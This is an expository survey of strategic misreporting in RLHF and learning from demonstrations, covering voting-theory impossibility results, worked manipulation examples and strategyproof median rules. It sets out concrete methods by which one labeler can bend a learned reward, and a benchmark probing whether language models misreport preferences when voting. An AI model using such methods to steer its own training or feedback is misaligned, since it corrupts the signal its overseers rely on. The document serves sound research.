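An annotator may have less incentive to steer. She may never use the model she helps to train, her labels are a small part of a large dataset, and she may care more about finishing quickly than about changing the policy. But people in the ultimatum experiments changed their choices when training an AI they would never encounter, even though doing so lost them a little money. An annotator with no personal stake may therefore still give labels that depart from her ordinary judgments, especially where she has strong views about how an AI should treat other people.

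### Language models as voters

Language models now act as labelers too. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether they misreport when given preferences and a reason to do so. The benchmark consists of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. In each one, the model receives a ranking of the candidates to treat as its true preference, sees the other four ballots, and casts its own.

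The elections use five voting rules. Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-place votes, Borda gives points for every position in a ranking, and approval voting counts how many voters find each candidate acceptable. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, and Copeland's rule counts victories in head-to-head contests. With so few candidates, a program can try every ballot the model could cast (120 at most) and record which ones would elect a candidate the model prefers to the winner under honest voting. Only half the elections contain such a ballot, so the benchmark can also detect a model that lies for no benefit.

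The design calls for four models and four prompts. One prompt tells the model to vote honestly, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one stresses the civic importance of honesty, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory. This would produce 9,600 responses, but the paper reports scores only for simple baseline strategies and none for language models, so it doesn't answer the question in its title.

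Those scores do show that a voter gains little by lying blindly. In elections where a profitable lie exists, a random ballot is profitable 22% of the time. But random ballots also elect candidates the voter likes less, so on average they improve the winner by only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 places for the best possible ballot. Nearly all of the available gain therefore depends on knowing how the rule works and what the others have reported.

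Full results would be better evidence of ability than of inclination, because each prompt gives the model its preferences and shows it every other ballot. A model that labels outputs usually has neither. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite evidence that machines can learn to manipulate with less information. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate under eight voting methods, and found Borda comparatively easy to exploit and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard. Those networks were trained to manipulate, whereas a language model in the new benchmark would have to work out from a written description of the election which false ballot would get it a better outcome.

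## How one person can bend the learned reward

The experiments with people don't show how far one false report can move a learned policy. In a worked example the true preferences are known, so anyone can compute the policy that results from each possible report and see who gains. Researchers have used such examples to find false reports that benefit the demonstrator or labeler who makes them. Whether labelers can gain this way in ordinary RLHF is disputed. One paper concludes that they have a reason to misreport, and another proves that under certain conditions they don't.

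### A demonstrator on a grid

Fickinger and colleagues study an attack on a robot that learns from two teachers, each of whom gives it one demonstration. The robot fits a single reward to both paths and then acts to maximize it. The fitting method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that a person with reward weights w takes a path ξ with probability proportional to exp(w · φ(ξ)), where the feature count φ(ξ) is the total amount of each feature along the path. The method chooses the weights that make the observed paths most likely. At those weights, the model's expected feature counts equal the average counts in the data, so a demonstrator who controls that average controls the learned reward.

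Suppose the second demonstrator has true weights w, and write E[φ|w] for the feature counts of a policy that serves only her. To bring the average of the two paths to that point, she has to show

$$\phi(\xi^2) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid w] - \phi(\xi^1)$$

With two demonstrators, one of them shows twice what she wants minus what the other person shows. The delivery robot's 15 metres comes from the same calculation with three demonstrators.

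On a grid, however, there may be no path with those counts. If the first demonstrator crosses some feature 30 times and she would never cross it, her target for that feature is minus 30. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have a solver look for a path that scores well on

$$\text{her own reward along the path} \;-\; \lambda \times \lVert \text{the path's feature counts} - \text{the target} \rVert^2$$

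The number λ says how much she cares about the robot's later behavior compared with her own demonstration.

The experiment used a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40-step paths. The second demonstrator's weights were (0.9, 1, 0). When the first demonstrator's weights were (1, 0, 0), the second did best by walking the path she really preferred. When the first demonstrator's weights were (0, 0, 1), the solver found a path that served the second better than the honest one.

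Fickinger and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the weights suggest a reason. The first opponent wants feature 1, which the second demonstrator likes almost as much as her favorite, feature 2. She loses only 0.1 for each unit of feature 1 the robot collects instead of feature 2. The other opponent wants feature 3, which is worth nothing to her, so she loses 1 for each unit of feature 3 the robot collects instead of feature 2. To lie, she has to demonstrate a path she likes less, whichever opponent she faces. When the opponent has similar tastes, the gain from the robot's later behavior is probably too small to make up for that.

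Her best demonstration thus depends on who else is teaching. Under a strategyproof rule, the honest path would have been best against both opponents. One grid and two opponents are little evidence of how often a demonstrator can gain by misreporting. She also knows the other person's path exactly, which real demonstrators rarely would. On the other hand, the solver finds only an approximately best response, so an even better dishonest path may have been available to her.

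### Two labelers and one false weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing RLHF methods can be manipulated even though they fit a separate reward to each person. Pessimistic Social Welfare scores each policy by the lowest welfare that is plausible given the data, and picks the policy with the highest score. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that is best for the worst-off person. The counterexamples assume enough data to recover everyone's reported weights exactly, so they do not depend on estimation error.

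The system has to choose between response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and response b, with features (3/4, 0). The numbers below are for Pessimistic Social Welfare.

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total when both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

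When the labelers report honestly, the system chooses a, and labeler 1 gets 1/2. If she claims to dislike the second feature, though she is indifferent to it, the system chooses b and she gets 3/4. Labeler 2 drops from 1/2 to 0, and social welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

Labeler 1's lie is hard to see in her labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when she answers honestly she picks b over a in 56% of comparisons, because the difference in value is only 1/4. Her false weights raise that to 68%, so changing about 12 of every 100 answers is enough to determine the policy.

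Capping the length of the weight vector would not prevent this manipulation, even though her false vector is longer than her true one. If she reports the weights (0.45, −0.89), whose length is just under 1, the reported totals are about 0.28 for a and 0.34 for b, so b still wins.

For MaxMin-RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues change only labeler 2's weights, to (1/2, 1/2). Response a is worth 1/2 to each labeler, while b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2. The worse-off labeler gets 1/2 under a and 3/8 under b, so the system chooses a. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth 0 to her. The lowest reported value is now 0 under a and 3/8 under b, so the system switches to b.

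This calculation assumes that the system must choose one response. If it can randomize, the same lie makes it give b with probability 4/7. Labeler 1 then gets 9/14, or about 0.64, which is less than 3/4 but still more than she gets by being honest. Because the rule protects the worst-off person, everyone has a reason to appear badly off. Labeler 1 can do better by reporting the weights (0.4, −0.9), which make a appear to be worth −0.25 to her and b 0.3. She then looks like the worse-off person whatever the system does, so it always gives b.

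### A large weight on something nobody wants

The first of those lies eliminated a quarter of the available welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeler, by lying, eliminates nearly all of it under Pessimistic Social Welfare for a tiny gain.

Suppose there are eleven labelers and three features. Ten labelers have weights (0.1, 0, 0) and the eleventh has weights (0, 1, 0), so nobody cares about the third feature. No weight vector may be longer than 1. Response a has features (0.9999, 0, 0), and response b has features (0, 0.01, 0.99995). If everyone is honest, the totals are 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b, so a wins. If the eleventh labeler instead reports (0, 0, 1), b's reported total rises to 0.99995 and b narrowly wins. The true total of the winning response falls by 99%, while the eleventh labeler gains 0.01.

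Exaggerating her real preference would not have worked, because she already reports the largest weight allowed on the second feature and b contains almost none of it. She can instead claim to value the third feature, because b has a lot of it and a has none. Similarly, a demonstrator who slightly prefers a delivery route for its smoother pavement might claim to love fountains because the route passes one. The developer can't dismiss fountains as irrelevant, since the reports are the only evidence of what people care about, and one person has reported caring about fountains a great deal. Her labels look unremarkable. She picks b 73% of the time, compared with about 50% if she labeled honestly.

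In the general version, M is the maximum length of a weight vector, L is the maximum length of a feature vector, and ε is the liar's gain, which can be as small as one likes. The other k − 1 labelers each put a weight of M/(k − 1) on the first feature. The total is almost ML with honest reports, but the lie reduces it to ε. Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate a loss of at least ML − 3ε and conclude that the policy can be "almost arbitrarily bad".

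That figure is a loss in total reward, but social welfare is defined as an average, so the absolute loss should be divided by k. With eleven labelers, the average drops from about 0.091 to 0.0009, a loss of 0.09 rather than 0.99. The approximation ratio doesn't change, because the policy's welfare and the best possible welfare are both divided by k. The policy still achieves only 1% of the best possible welfare. Averaging people's ideal distances was less fragile, since one liar there could raise the total loss to at most n times the minimum.

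The correction matters for large groups. If the learner caps reports at length M, a single report can shift the balance between two policies by at most 2ML. A lie that benefits the liar therefore can't reduce total reward by more than 2ML, or average reward by more than 2ML/k. One liar among thousands can wipe out nearly all the welfare only if the average person had little reward to lose, as in the example, where ten people care about a by just 0.1 each. Several liars could do more damage, and the bound doesn't cover their combined effect.

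### Pooled comparisons as an election

Neither of these methods is ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the share of comparisons each one wins. Write p(y, y′) for the share of labels that favor y over y′, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, every response y satisfies

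$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} p(y, y')$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y, and the right side is the number y actually gets. Since the left side grows with r(y), a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to score each response separately. (A small penalty keeps the rewards finite when some response never wins, and it doesn't affect the order.)

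A voter can easily manipulate a Borda election by ranking a strong rival lower than she really would. Suppose five labelers compare four responses. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. A response gets one point for each comparison it wins, so each first place is worth 3 points, each second 2 and each third 1. A leads B by 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer B answers as if her ranking were B, C, D, A, then A falls to 11 and B wins with 12.

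She has changed only two answers, by claiming that C and D are both better than A. She still compares A and B truthfully, and three of the five labelers still prefer A to B, but the pooled reward ranks B first. A response that beats every other one head to head can therefore lose overall, which An and Du count among the known failures of Borda-like training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the incentive to misreport from existing voting theory, which shows that under nearly every rule with three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. They didn't observe labelers doing this, but one of their examples suggests who might want to. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to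 leave it out. A single comparison lets a low-income student say which answer she prefers, but not how much it matters to her. She can push harder for her preferred answer by marking down other popular ones, and in this case the lie might even raise social welfare.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response, so developers can see where labelers disagree. They test this on data that mix different objectives and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but not on labelers who lie. Showing where labelers disagree doesn't by itself remove their reason to exaggerate.

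*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) applies the Borda argument to public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. Supporters of model A could vote for other models over A's closest rival, even when they think the rival is better, to lower the rival's score. Leaderboards suit this strategy because the list of candidates is fixed and everyone can see which model is in second place. The strategy is harder to use against RLHF. An and Du cite Dai and Fleisig's objection that a language model can produce a vast and structured range of outputs and changes as the data come in. A labeler who sees only the pairs assigned to her may not know which answer's score she needs to lower.

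### When honest labels are the best labels

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from nearly the same equation and arrive at a more reassuring result. Let α_z be the difference in features between the two responses in question z, and μ_z the share of labels that favor the first. The pooled weights θ̂ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z^\top \hat\theta))\,\alpha_z\big] = 0$$

When the deployed system faces the same mix of questions as in training and answers with the fitted probabilities σ, each person's expected reward is exactly what it would be if the system answered every question by copying a randomly drawn labeler's choice. This holds even if the model doesn't match the vote on each question, because errors on one can offset errors on another. This equivalence is why pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if labelers always pick the response they prefer. When every labeler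 has the same chance of being drawn on every question, that rule is a random dictatorship.

Both results assume labelers who make no random errors, so noise can't explain why they disagree. The Borda example shows what does. Let the lying labeler value B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, and suppose the system meets each of the six possible pairs equally often and answers in proportion to the fitted probabilities. Thirty points are shared among the four responses, so her expected reward is

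$$\frac{2 \times 13 + 3 \times 12 + 1 \times 5 + 0 \times 0}{30} \approx 2.23$$

if she is honest. After the lie, A has 11 points, B 12, C 6 and D 1, and her expected reward drops to 64/30, or about 2.13. She has taken two points from her second choice and given them to responses she likes less. When the system always gives the top response, that doesn't matter to her, because only first place counts. When it answers in proportion, she pays for every point.

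In standard RLHF, β in the training objective determines which case is closer. If the base policy gives all four responses equal probability, the trained policy produces each one with probability proportional to exp(β × r). Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the two sets of labels gives her the following expected rewards.

| How the system answers | Honest | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the six pairs, in proportion | 2.23 | 2.13 |
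| All four responses, β = 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| All four responses, β = 2 | 2.31 | 2.61 |
| All four responses, β = 10 | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| Always the top response | 2 | 3 |
| Only A against B, in proportion | 2.40 | 2.57 |

At β = 1 the lie makes no noticeable difference to her, and by β = 10 it helps her almost as much as it would in an election with a single winner. A developer who raises β to get more out of the reward model also moves from the conditions of Wojtowicz and colleagues toward those of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

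The last row of the table differs only in what users ask. Training still covers all six pairs, but users only ask the system to choose between A and B. Before the lie, the system picks B 40% of the time, in line with the vote. Afterwards it picks B 57% of the time, although the vote on that pair is unchanged. Each response has a single score fitted to all its comparisons, so her false answers about C and D also lower A's score relative to B's. When every pair comes up in deployment, she loses more than four times as much from the lie on the other five pairs as she gains on this one.

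More data would not remove this misfit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of the labels favor the first response over the second, two thirds favor the second over the third, and two thirds favor the third over the first. To match these votes, the reward differences (first minus second, second minus third, and third minus first) would each have to equal log 2, about 0.69. But these differences always add up to zero, so no reward model can fit all three votes. The paper also shows that a more detailed representation of the responses can make this problem worse, because a single score then has to fit more comparisons.

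The condition that training match deployment is hard to meet for a language model. Developers typically collect comparisons on answers from an earlier version of the model, and users later ask different questions and get different answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of deployment questions may be unknown in practice. People who can pick their own questions have another way to manipulate the result. *Leaderboard Hacking* describes users who exploit the equal weight of every vote by choosing prompts on which their favorite model does well.

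### How strongly a labeler can speak

Everything in the table assumes that a labeler can only choose which side to favor. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, where answers are random draws, she can also misreport how strong her preference is. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is then always open to manipulation, even if the system answers in proportion to the fitted probabilities and the questions match. A labeler gets a policy she prefers by multiplying all her weights by a number above 1, and a larger number always gets her a better one, so no misreport is optimal.

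The gain is small, however, if many people label. Suppose 100 labelers have equal influence and one of them prefers a response by 1 unit. Her honest labels would favor it 73% of the time. If she always picks it, the system's probability of giving that response rises by about 0.27 percentage points, which is worth 0.0027 units to her. A stronger preference gives her more at stake but less room to exaggerate, and the product of the two peaks at about 0.28 units, when the preference is about 1.3 units. So with k equally influential labelers, no one can gain more than about 0.28/k units per question on average by lying. By the earlier definition, pooled training is approximately strategyproof under these conditions, and the guarantee gets stronger as more people take part.

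Separate fitting offers no such protection. The labeler in the earlier example moved an average by a whole unit by picking B 99.9% of the time instead of 98%. In pooled data, the same change raises B's share of her own votes by less than two percentage points. Pooling limits what she can gain by exaggerating because it ignores most of the information about how strongly people feel, including the sincere information that a welfare-maximizing rule would need.

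Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound how far pooled RLHF with noisy labels can be from the strategyproof rule it approaches. The bound shrinks exponentially as each labeler's weakest preference, across all the questions the system will face, gets stronger. If every labeler prefers one response by at least 3 units on every question, the exponential factor is about 0.05. A single question on which every labeler's preference is only 0.1 raises the factor to 0.90, and the bound then guarantees very little.

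## Why no general rule is both strategyproof and responsive to everyone

Averaging rewards, protecting the worst-off person and pooling comparisons can all give somebody a reason to lie. Voting theorists showed in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule, which never gives anyone a reason to lie, has to ignore almost everyone or almost every option unless the designer can rule out some preferences in advance. The same result limits learning from demonstrations and from labels.

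### The theorem for votes and for lotteries

A voting rule takes each person's ranking of some alternatives and picks a winner. It is *dictatorial* if it always picks the favorite of one fixed person. It is a *two-outcome rule* if only two alternatives, fixed in advance, can ever win. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, as *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) recounts. The theorem applies when people may hold any ranking and the rule involves no chance. Under those conditions, every strategyproof rule is either dictatorial or a two-outcome rule.

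Asking people for more than a ranking doesn't avoid the impossibility. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that Gibbard's version also covers ballots on which voters grade the candidates. A set of labels or a demonstration is also a kind of ballot.

Lotteries help a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn rankings into probabilities of winning. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is equivalent to drawing a simpler rule at random and applying it. Each simpler rule either has only two possible outcomes or is *unilateral*, meaning that only one person's report affects the result. For instance, a rule might roll a die, hold a majority vote between A and B on a five or six, and otherwise give a randomly drawn person her favorite. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended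 the result to reports of any form, provided there are finitely many people, alternatives and possible reports.

A unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. It could give one person her first or second choice with equal probability, and she would still have no reason to lie. But Gibbard showed that if a strategyproof rule never picks an alternative when everyone prefers some other one, it must be a random mixture of dictatorships.

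Such a mixture can still leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose 100 people have different favorites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. If the rule picks one person at random and selects her favorite, each person has a 1% chance of getting her own favorite and a 99% chance of getting something she may hate. All 100 would rather have the shared second choice for certain. A strategyproof rule can guarantee that no other lottery is better for everyone only if it always follows the same person's preferences.

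### Why honesty leads to a dictator

Three labelers rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no response beats both others head to head. Any rule that picks such a response when one exists must choose some other way here. Suppose it picks A.

The second labeler likes A least. If she reports C, B, A instead, C beats both A and B by two votes to one, so the rule has to pick C, which she prefers to A. If the rule had picked B, the third labeler could have gained by misreporting in the same way, and if it had picked C, the first labeler could have.

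The general proof doesn't assume that the rule follows the majority. It starts by showing that a strategyproof rule ignores certain changes. Suppose the rule picks A, and one voter then changes her ranking while keeping below A everything that was already below it. The rule must still pick A. If it switched to B, there would be two cases:

- If she originally ranked B above A, she could get B by reporting the new ranking when the old one was true.
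- If she originally ranked B below A, it is still below A. She could then get A by reporting the old ranking when the new one was true.

Either way, a lie pays.

Next, if we move any two alternatives to the top of everyone's ranking and keep each person's order between them, one of the two must win. By the previous step, the winner depends only on how each person orders that pair. Repeating this for every pair produces a consistent group ranking. Kenneth Arrow had already proved in 1951 that with three or more alternatives, a group ranking built this way can respect unanimous preferences only by copying one person's ranking, which makes that person the dictator. Majority voting avoids this conclusion only because its pairwise results can form a cycle, as they did for the three labelers, and that cycle made it possible to gain by lying.

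### From votes to demonstrations

Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem to robots by treating demonstrations as ballots and the robot's possible trajectories, or complete paths through the task, as the alternatives. As before, a person's utility combines what she gets from her own demonstration and from the robot's later behavior, here with weights α and 1 − α.

Theorem 2 covers deterministic learning rules when α is small enough. If each person has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others show, then either the robot is limited to two trajectories or one person chooses what it does. Theorem 3 extends this to rules that use lotteries, where the only possibilities are mixtures of two-outcome rules and rules that depend on one person's demonstration. Neither theorem requires the best demonstration to be honest, so the same limits apply to rules under which everyone's best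 demonstration is dishonest.

However, the theorems are too strong as stated. Gibbard's result applies when people can rank the alternatives in any order, but in this model a person's reward adds up over the states that the robot visits, which excludes some rankings of trajectories. For example, a robot might pass two pedestrians in turn, going left or right of each. Since rewards add up, a person's preference about the second pedestrian doesn't depend on what the robot did at the first. The robot could pass each pedestrian on the side that most of three demonstrators took. No demonstrator could gain by taking a side they didn't prefer, all four trajectories would be possible, and nobody would be a dictator.

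The impossibility holds for a task such as choosing one of three destinations, where a person can rank the trajectories in any order. A learning rule meant for every task has to handle this one, so the impossibility applies to that rule as well.

### From votes to labels

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the corresponding result for RLHF by turning an election into a training problem with a single prompt, where each of the m alternatives becomes a response. The feature vector of response ℓ has a 1 in position ℓ and zeros elsewhere, so the ℓ-th entry of a labeler's reward parameter is the value she places on that response.

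A voter's ranking of m responses then becomes a reward parameter. Her first choice has weight 1, her second has weight 1 − δ, and each lower choice, in place j, has weight δ(m − j), where δ is a very small positive number. With four responses and δ = 0.01, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, which keeps the responses in the order she ranked them.

Any RLHF method can now serve as a voting rule. The method trains a policy on labels that match these weights, and the policy's response is the winner. A voter who could gain by reporting a false ranking corresponds to a labeler who could gain by reporting false weights, so if the RLHF method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies.

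Both remaining possibilities can lead to poor results. If the policy can only ever give one of two responses, it earns almost nothing when all labelers agree and rank those two near the bottom. To avoid this, it must always give a unanimous group its first or second choice. Any two responses could be those top choices, so at most one response can be excluded from ever winning. With four or more responses, at least three can therefore win, and the rule must be dictatorial.

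Now suppose labeler 1 is the dictator. Her favorite is everyone else's last choice, while her second choice is everyone else's first. The policy gives her favorite, which is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other k − 1 labelers. Her second choice would have been worth 1 − δ to her and 1 to each of the others, or k − δ in total. The share of welfare lost is

$$\frac{(k-\delta) - 1}{k-\delta} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{k-1}{k} \quad \text{as } \delta \to 0$$

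With k labelers, no strategyproof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The worst-case loss is therefore at least 80% with five labelers and 99% with 100. More data would not help, because the limit holds even when the reported weights are known.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to randomized policies, but their proof has a gap. They treat every randomized strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and two-outcome rules, then consider labelers with different favorites but the same second choice. Dictatorships never pick that second choice, but the theorem also allows a rule that draws a labeler at random and gives her first or second choice with equal probability. This rule picks the shared second choice half the time, so it keeps at least about half the welfare however many labelers there are.

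A different example closes the gap. Each labeler has nine favorites that nobody else likes and ranks the shared response tenth, and all ten are worth nearly 1 to her. If a unilateral rule treats all responses alike, it can't give her tenth choice a higher probability than any of the nine above it, or she would swap the two in her report. The shared response therefore wins at most a tenth of the time. A rule that favors particular responses does no better in the worst case, since the shared response may be one it disfavors. Two-outcome rules rarely include the shared response when there are many others. If every labeler ranks the shared response even lower, its probability can be made arbitrarily small, and the guarantee falls to 1/k again.

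If no reward is negative, random dictatorship with equal chances achieves this 1/k. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of being drawn, and when she is drawn, she gets at least as much as she would under the policy that is best for the group.

### Rules that produce a ranking

A reward model scores every response, so its output is closer to a full ranking than to a single winner. Lederer (2026) shows in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that choosing a full ranking instead of a single winner mostly doesn't leave more room for compromise.

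In his model, each person wants to minimize the Kemeny distance between the output ranking and her own, which is the number of pairs of alternatives the two rankings order differently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out a good strategyproof rule here, because it assumes that people can have any preference over the possible outputs. In this model, someone's ranking of four alternatives already determines how she compares all 24 possible outputs. With three or fewer alternatives, the Kemeny rule is both good and strategyproof. It picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports.

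With four alternatives, the Kemeny rule is not strategyproof. Lederer gives an example with five voters in which the fourth voter's true ranking is b, c, d, a. When everyone is honest, the output is d, a, b, c, which disagrees with her true ranking on four of the six pairs. If she swaps b and c in her report, the output becomes c, d, a, b, which disagrees with her true ranking on only three.

His main theorem rules out every method that satisfies three conditions:

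- *Anonymity*: the output doesn't depend on who submitted which ranking.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the output.
- *Strategyproofness*: nobody can bring the output closer to her true ranking, in Kemeny distance, by misreporting.

No rule satisfies all three when there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. Lederer used a computer search to prove that no such rule exists in the two smallest cases, with two and four voters. He then extended these results to larger numbers by hand. One of the computer's proofs is more than 20 pages long in readable form, so a separate proof-checking program verified the theorem.

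The theorem needs some restriction on the number of voters, because rules that meet all three conditions exist for four alternatives and three or five voters. It doesn't cover larger odd numbers of voters. A second theorem covers many of those cases by replacing anonymity and unanimity with the requirement that the output match the majority's pairwise preferences whenever these form a consistent ranking. No strategyproof rule meets this requirement with four or more alternatives and at least nine voters, except possibly with 10, 12, 14 or 16 voters.

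Dropping anonymity also changes the result, because some rules that treat voters unequally are strategyproof and unanimous without being dictatorial. The Kemeny rule meets a weaker standard for any number of alternatives, in which a voter's lie can't bring some pairs in the output into line with their true ranking without putting others out of line. In the example, the fourth voter gained two pairs and lost one.

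This describes labelers less well if they care about some pairs more than others. For example, someone who will see only the model's best answers has little reason to care how the bad ones are ranked.

### The premises, and what happens without them

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. With only two, such as answering a request or refusing it, majority voting is strategyproof and counts everyone equally. Most learned policies have far more than two possible outcomes. A developer could let labelers vote between two finished policies, but whoever chose those two would already have made most of the decision. If the labelers influence that choice, they may have a reason to lie at that stage.

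The impossibility result also assumes that the designer cannot rule out any ranking. Linear rewards restrict rankings less than they may seem to, since d features generally let people rank d + 1 responses in any order. The delivery robot's reward has two features, the distance and its square. With unrestricted weights, people could rank distances of 1, 2 and 6 metres in all six possible orders, including those that put 2 metres last. If everyone's weight on the squared distance is −1, nobody ranks 2 metres last. Each person then has one ideal distance and likes the others less the further they are from it, which makes the median strategyproof.

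That assumption is plausible for a single distance but much less so for an essay or a whole delivery route. Fickinger and colleagues argue that rewards for real tasks often have several peaks, so designers can't count on the assumption holding. In voting theory, it is still the most productive way around the impossibility. Lederer notes that other attempts, such as allowing lotteries or several winners, have mostly led to stronger impossibility theorems.

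The basic theorem assumes that people care only about the outcome, not about the report itself. This fits labelers fairly well, because a false click takes no more effort than a true one, though some people dislike lying and some developers check labels. It fits a courier badly if she loses an hour's earnings by demonstrating a route she doesn't like. When people would lose more by misreporting than they could gain from it, honesty is their best choice, even under a rule that would otherwise reward lying.

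People also cannot pay or receive money based on their reports. If such payments were allowed, a designer could charge each person for the effect of her report on everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments seem more feasible for labelers, whom the developer already pays, than for pedestrians whom a robot passes.

Finally, honesty has to be best whatever the others report. A designer would have more rules to choose from if honesty only had to be best when everyone else is honest, or best on average given what people believe about one another. But under the first requirement, someone who suspects the others of exaggerating loses her reason to be honest. The second requires the designer to know people's beliefs, and labelers on a crowdsourcing platform may know almost nothing about one another.

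### Do the theorems matter in practice?

To gain by lying, a labeler often needs to know what the others will report. In the election with three labelers, the second labeler gained by moving C to the top. If the third labeler had ranked the responses C, B, A instead, the second labeler would have gotten her favorite, B, by being honest and C by telling the same lie. A cautious labeler who doesn't know what the others will report might well decide to be honest.

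Some learning rules take much less knowledge to manipulate. Under averaging, a demonstrator only has to know which direction to exaggerate in. Lack of information therefore protects an election much better than it protects an average, and the protection weakens if a developer publishes results between rounds of labeling.

Lederer suggests that a rule might be safe enough if the gain from lying were too small to justify the effort of learning others' preferences and working out a lie. He measures this with the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a voter can increase the number of pairs on which the output agrees with her. For Borda and similar scoring rules, the ratio has no limit, because an honest voter may agree with the output on no pairs. For the Kemeny rule with ten alternatives, it is between 35 and 45, so in the worst case a lie increases the number of pairs on which she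 agrees with the output from one to at least 35, out of 45. The best of the rules he examines orders alternatives by the worst place that any voter gives them, and its ratio with ten alternatives is 8. Typical gains could be much smaller than these worst cases, but none of the ratios is low enough to reassure a designer.

Computational difficulty could also be a barrier to misreporting. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* belongs to a line of research on voting systems in which finding the winner is easy but finding a beneficial lie is hard. This hardness usually means that no fast method works on every election, so beneficial lies may still be easy to find in most elections.

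Computational difficulty does little to protect robots that match the average features of demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a demonstrator can compute her best misleading path in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the task. On a grid of 30 cells with four possible moves, there are about 10²⁴ sequences of 40 moves, too many to check. But she can describe a path by how often it uses each move in each cell at each step, which takes only 4,800 numbers (30 × 4 × 40). Finding the values that bring the average closest to her target is then a standard least-squares problem. In the paper's grid experiment, the computation took very little time.

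A stronger objection is that one person hardly matters in a large group. Under the earlier bounds, the harm one labeler can do to average reward and the gain she can make from pooled training both shrink in proportion to 1/k. A large group offers less protection when only a few labelers see prompts on a given topic, or when many share an interest and misreport in the same direction.

The factor-k bound, by contrast, gets worse as the group grows. In the example behind it, if the policy gave labeler 1's second choice, she would have 1 − δ and everyone else would have 1, so only she could gain by lying, and by at most δ. The strategyproof rule does badly there only because it must also deter lies in every other possible election, including those where the gains are large. This is a strong argument for tolerating small gains from misreporting, especially in large groups.

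## Medians, votes and lotteries that reward honesty

If the designer can rule out some rankings of the possible policies, they can use much better rules. The simplest case is a policy that is a single number, such as the distance the delivery robot keeps from pedestrians.

### The median of one number

Preferences over a number are *single-peaked* if each person has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they lie from it in either direction. Values on opposite sides of the ideal can be ranked either way, so someone whose ideal is 6 metres may prefer 2 metres to 9, or 9 to 2.

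Suppose the robot takes the median of the three reports instead of their average. If the people's ideals are 1, 2 and 6 metres and they report them honestly, it keeps 2 metres. The third person wants more, but the median stays at 2 whether she reports 6, 15 or 1,000. If she reports less than 2, the median falls, which she likes even less. The first person wants less than 2, but she can only raise the median by misreporting, and the second already has her ideal. No one can gain by misreporting, whether or not the others are honest, because moving a report further from the median on the same side changes the average but not the median.

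Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, as *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts. He showed that the median is strategyproof and that it beats every other value in a head-to-head vote. In the robot example, the first two people would vote for 2 metres over any larger distance, and the last two would vote for it over any smaller one. Majority votes therefore can't form the cycle that made lying profitable in the three-labeler election.

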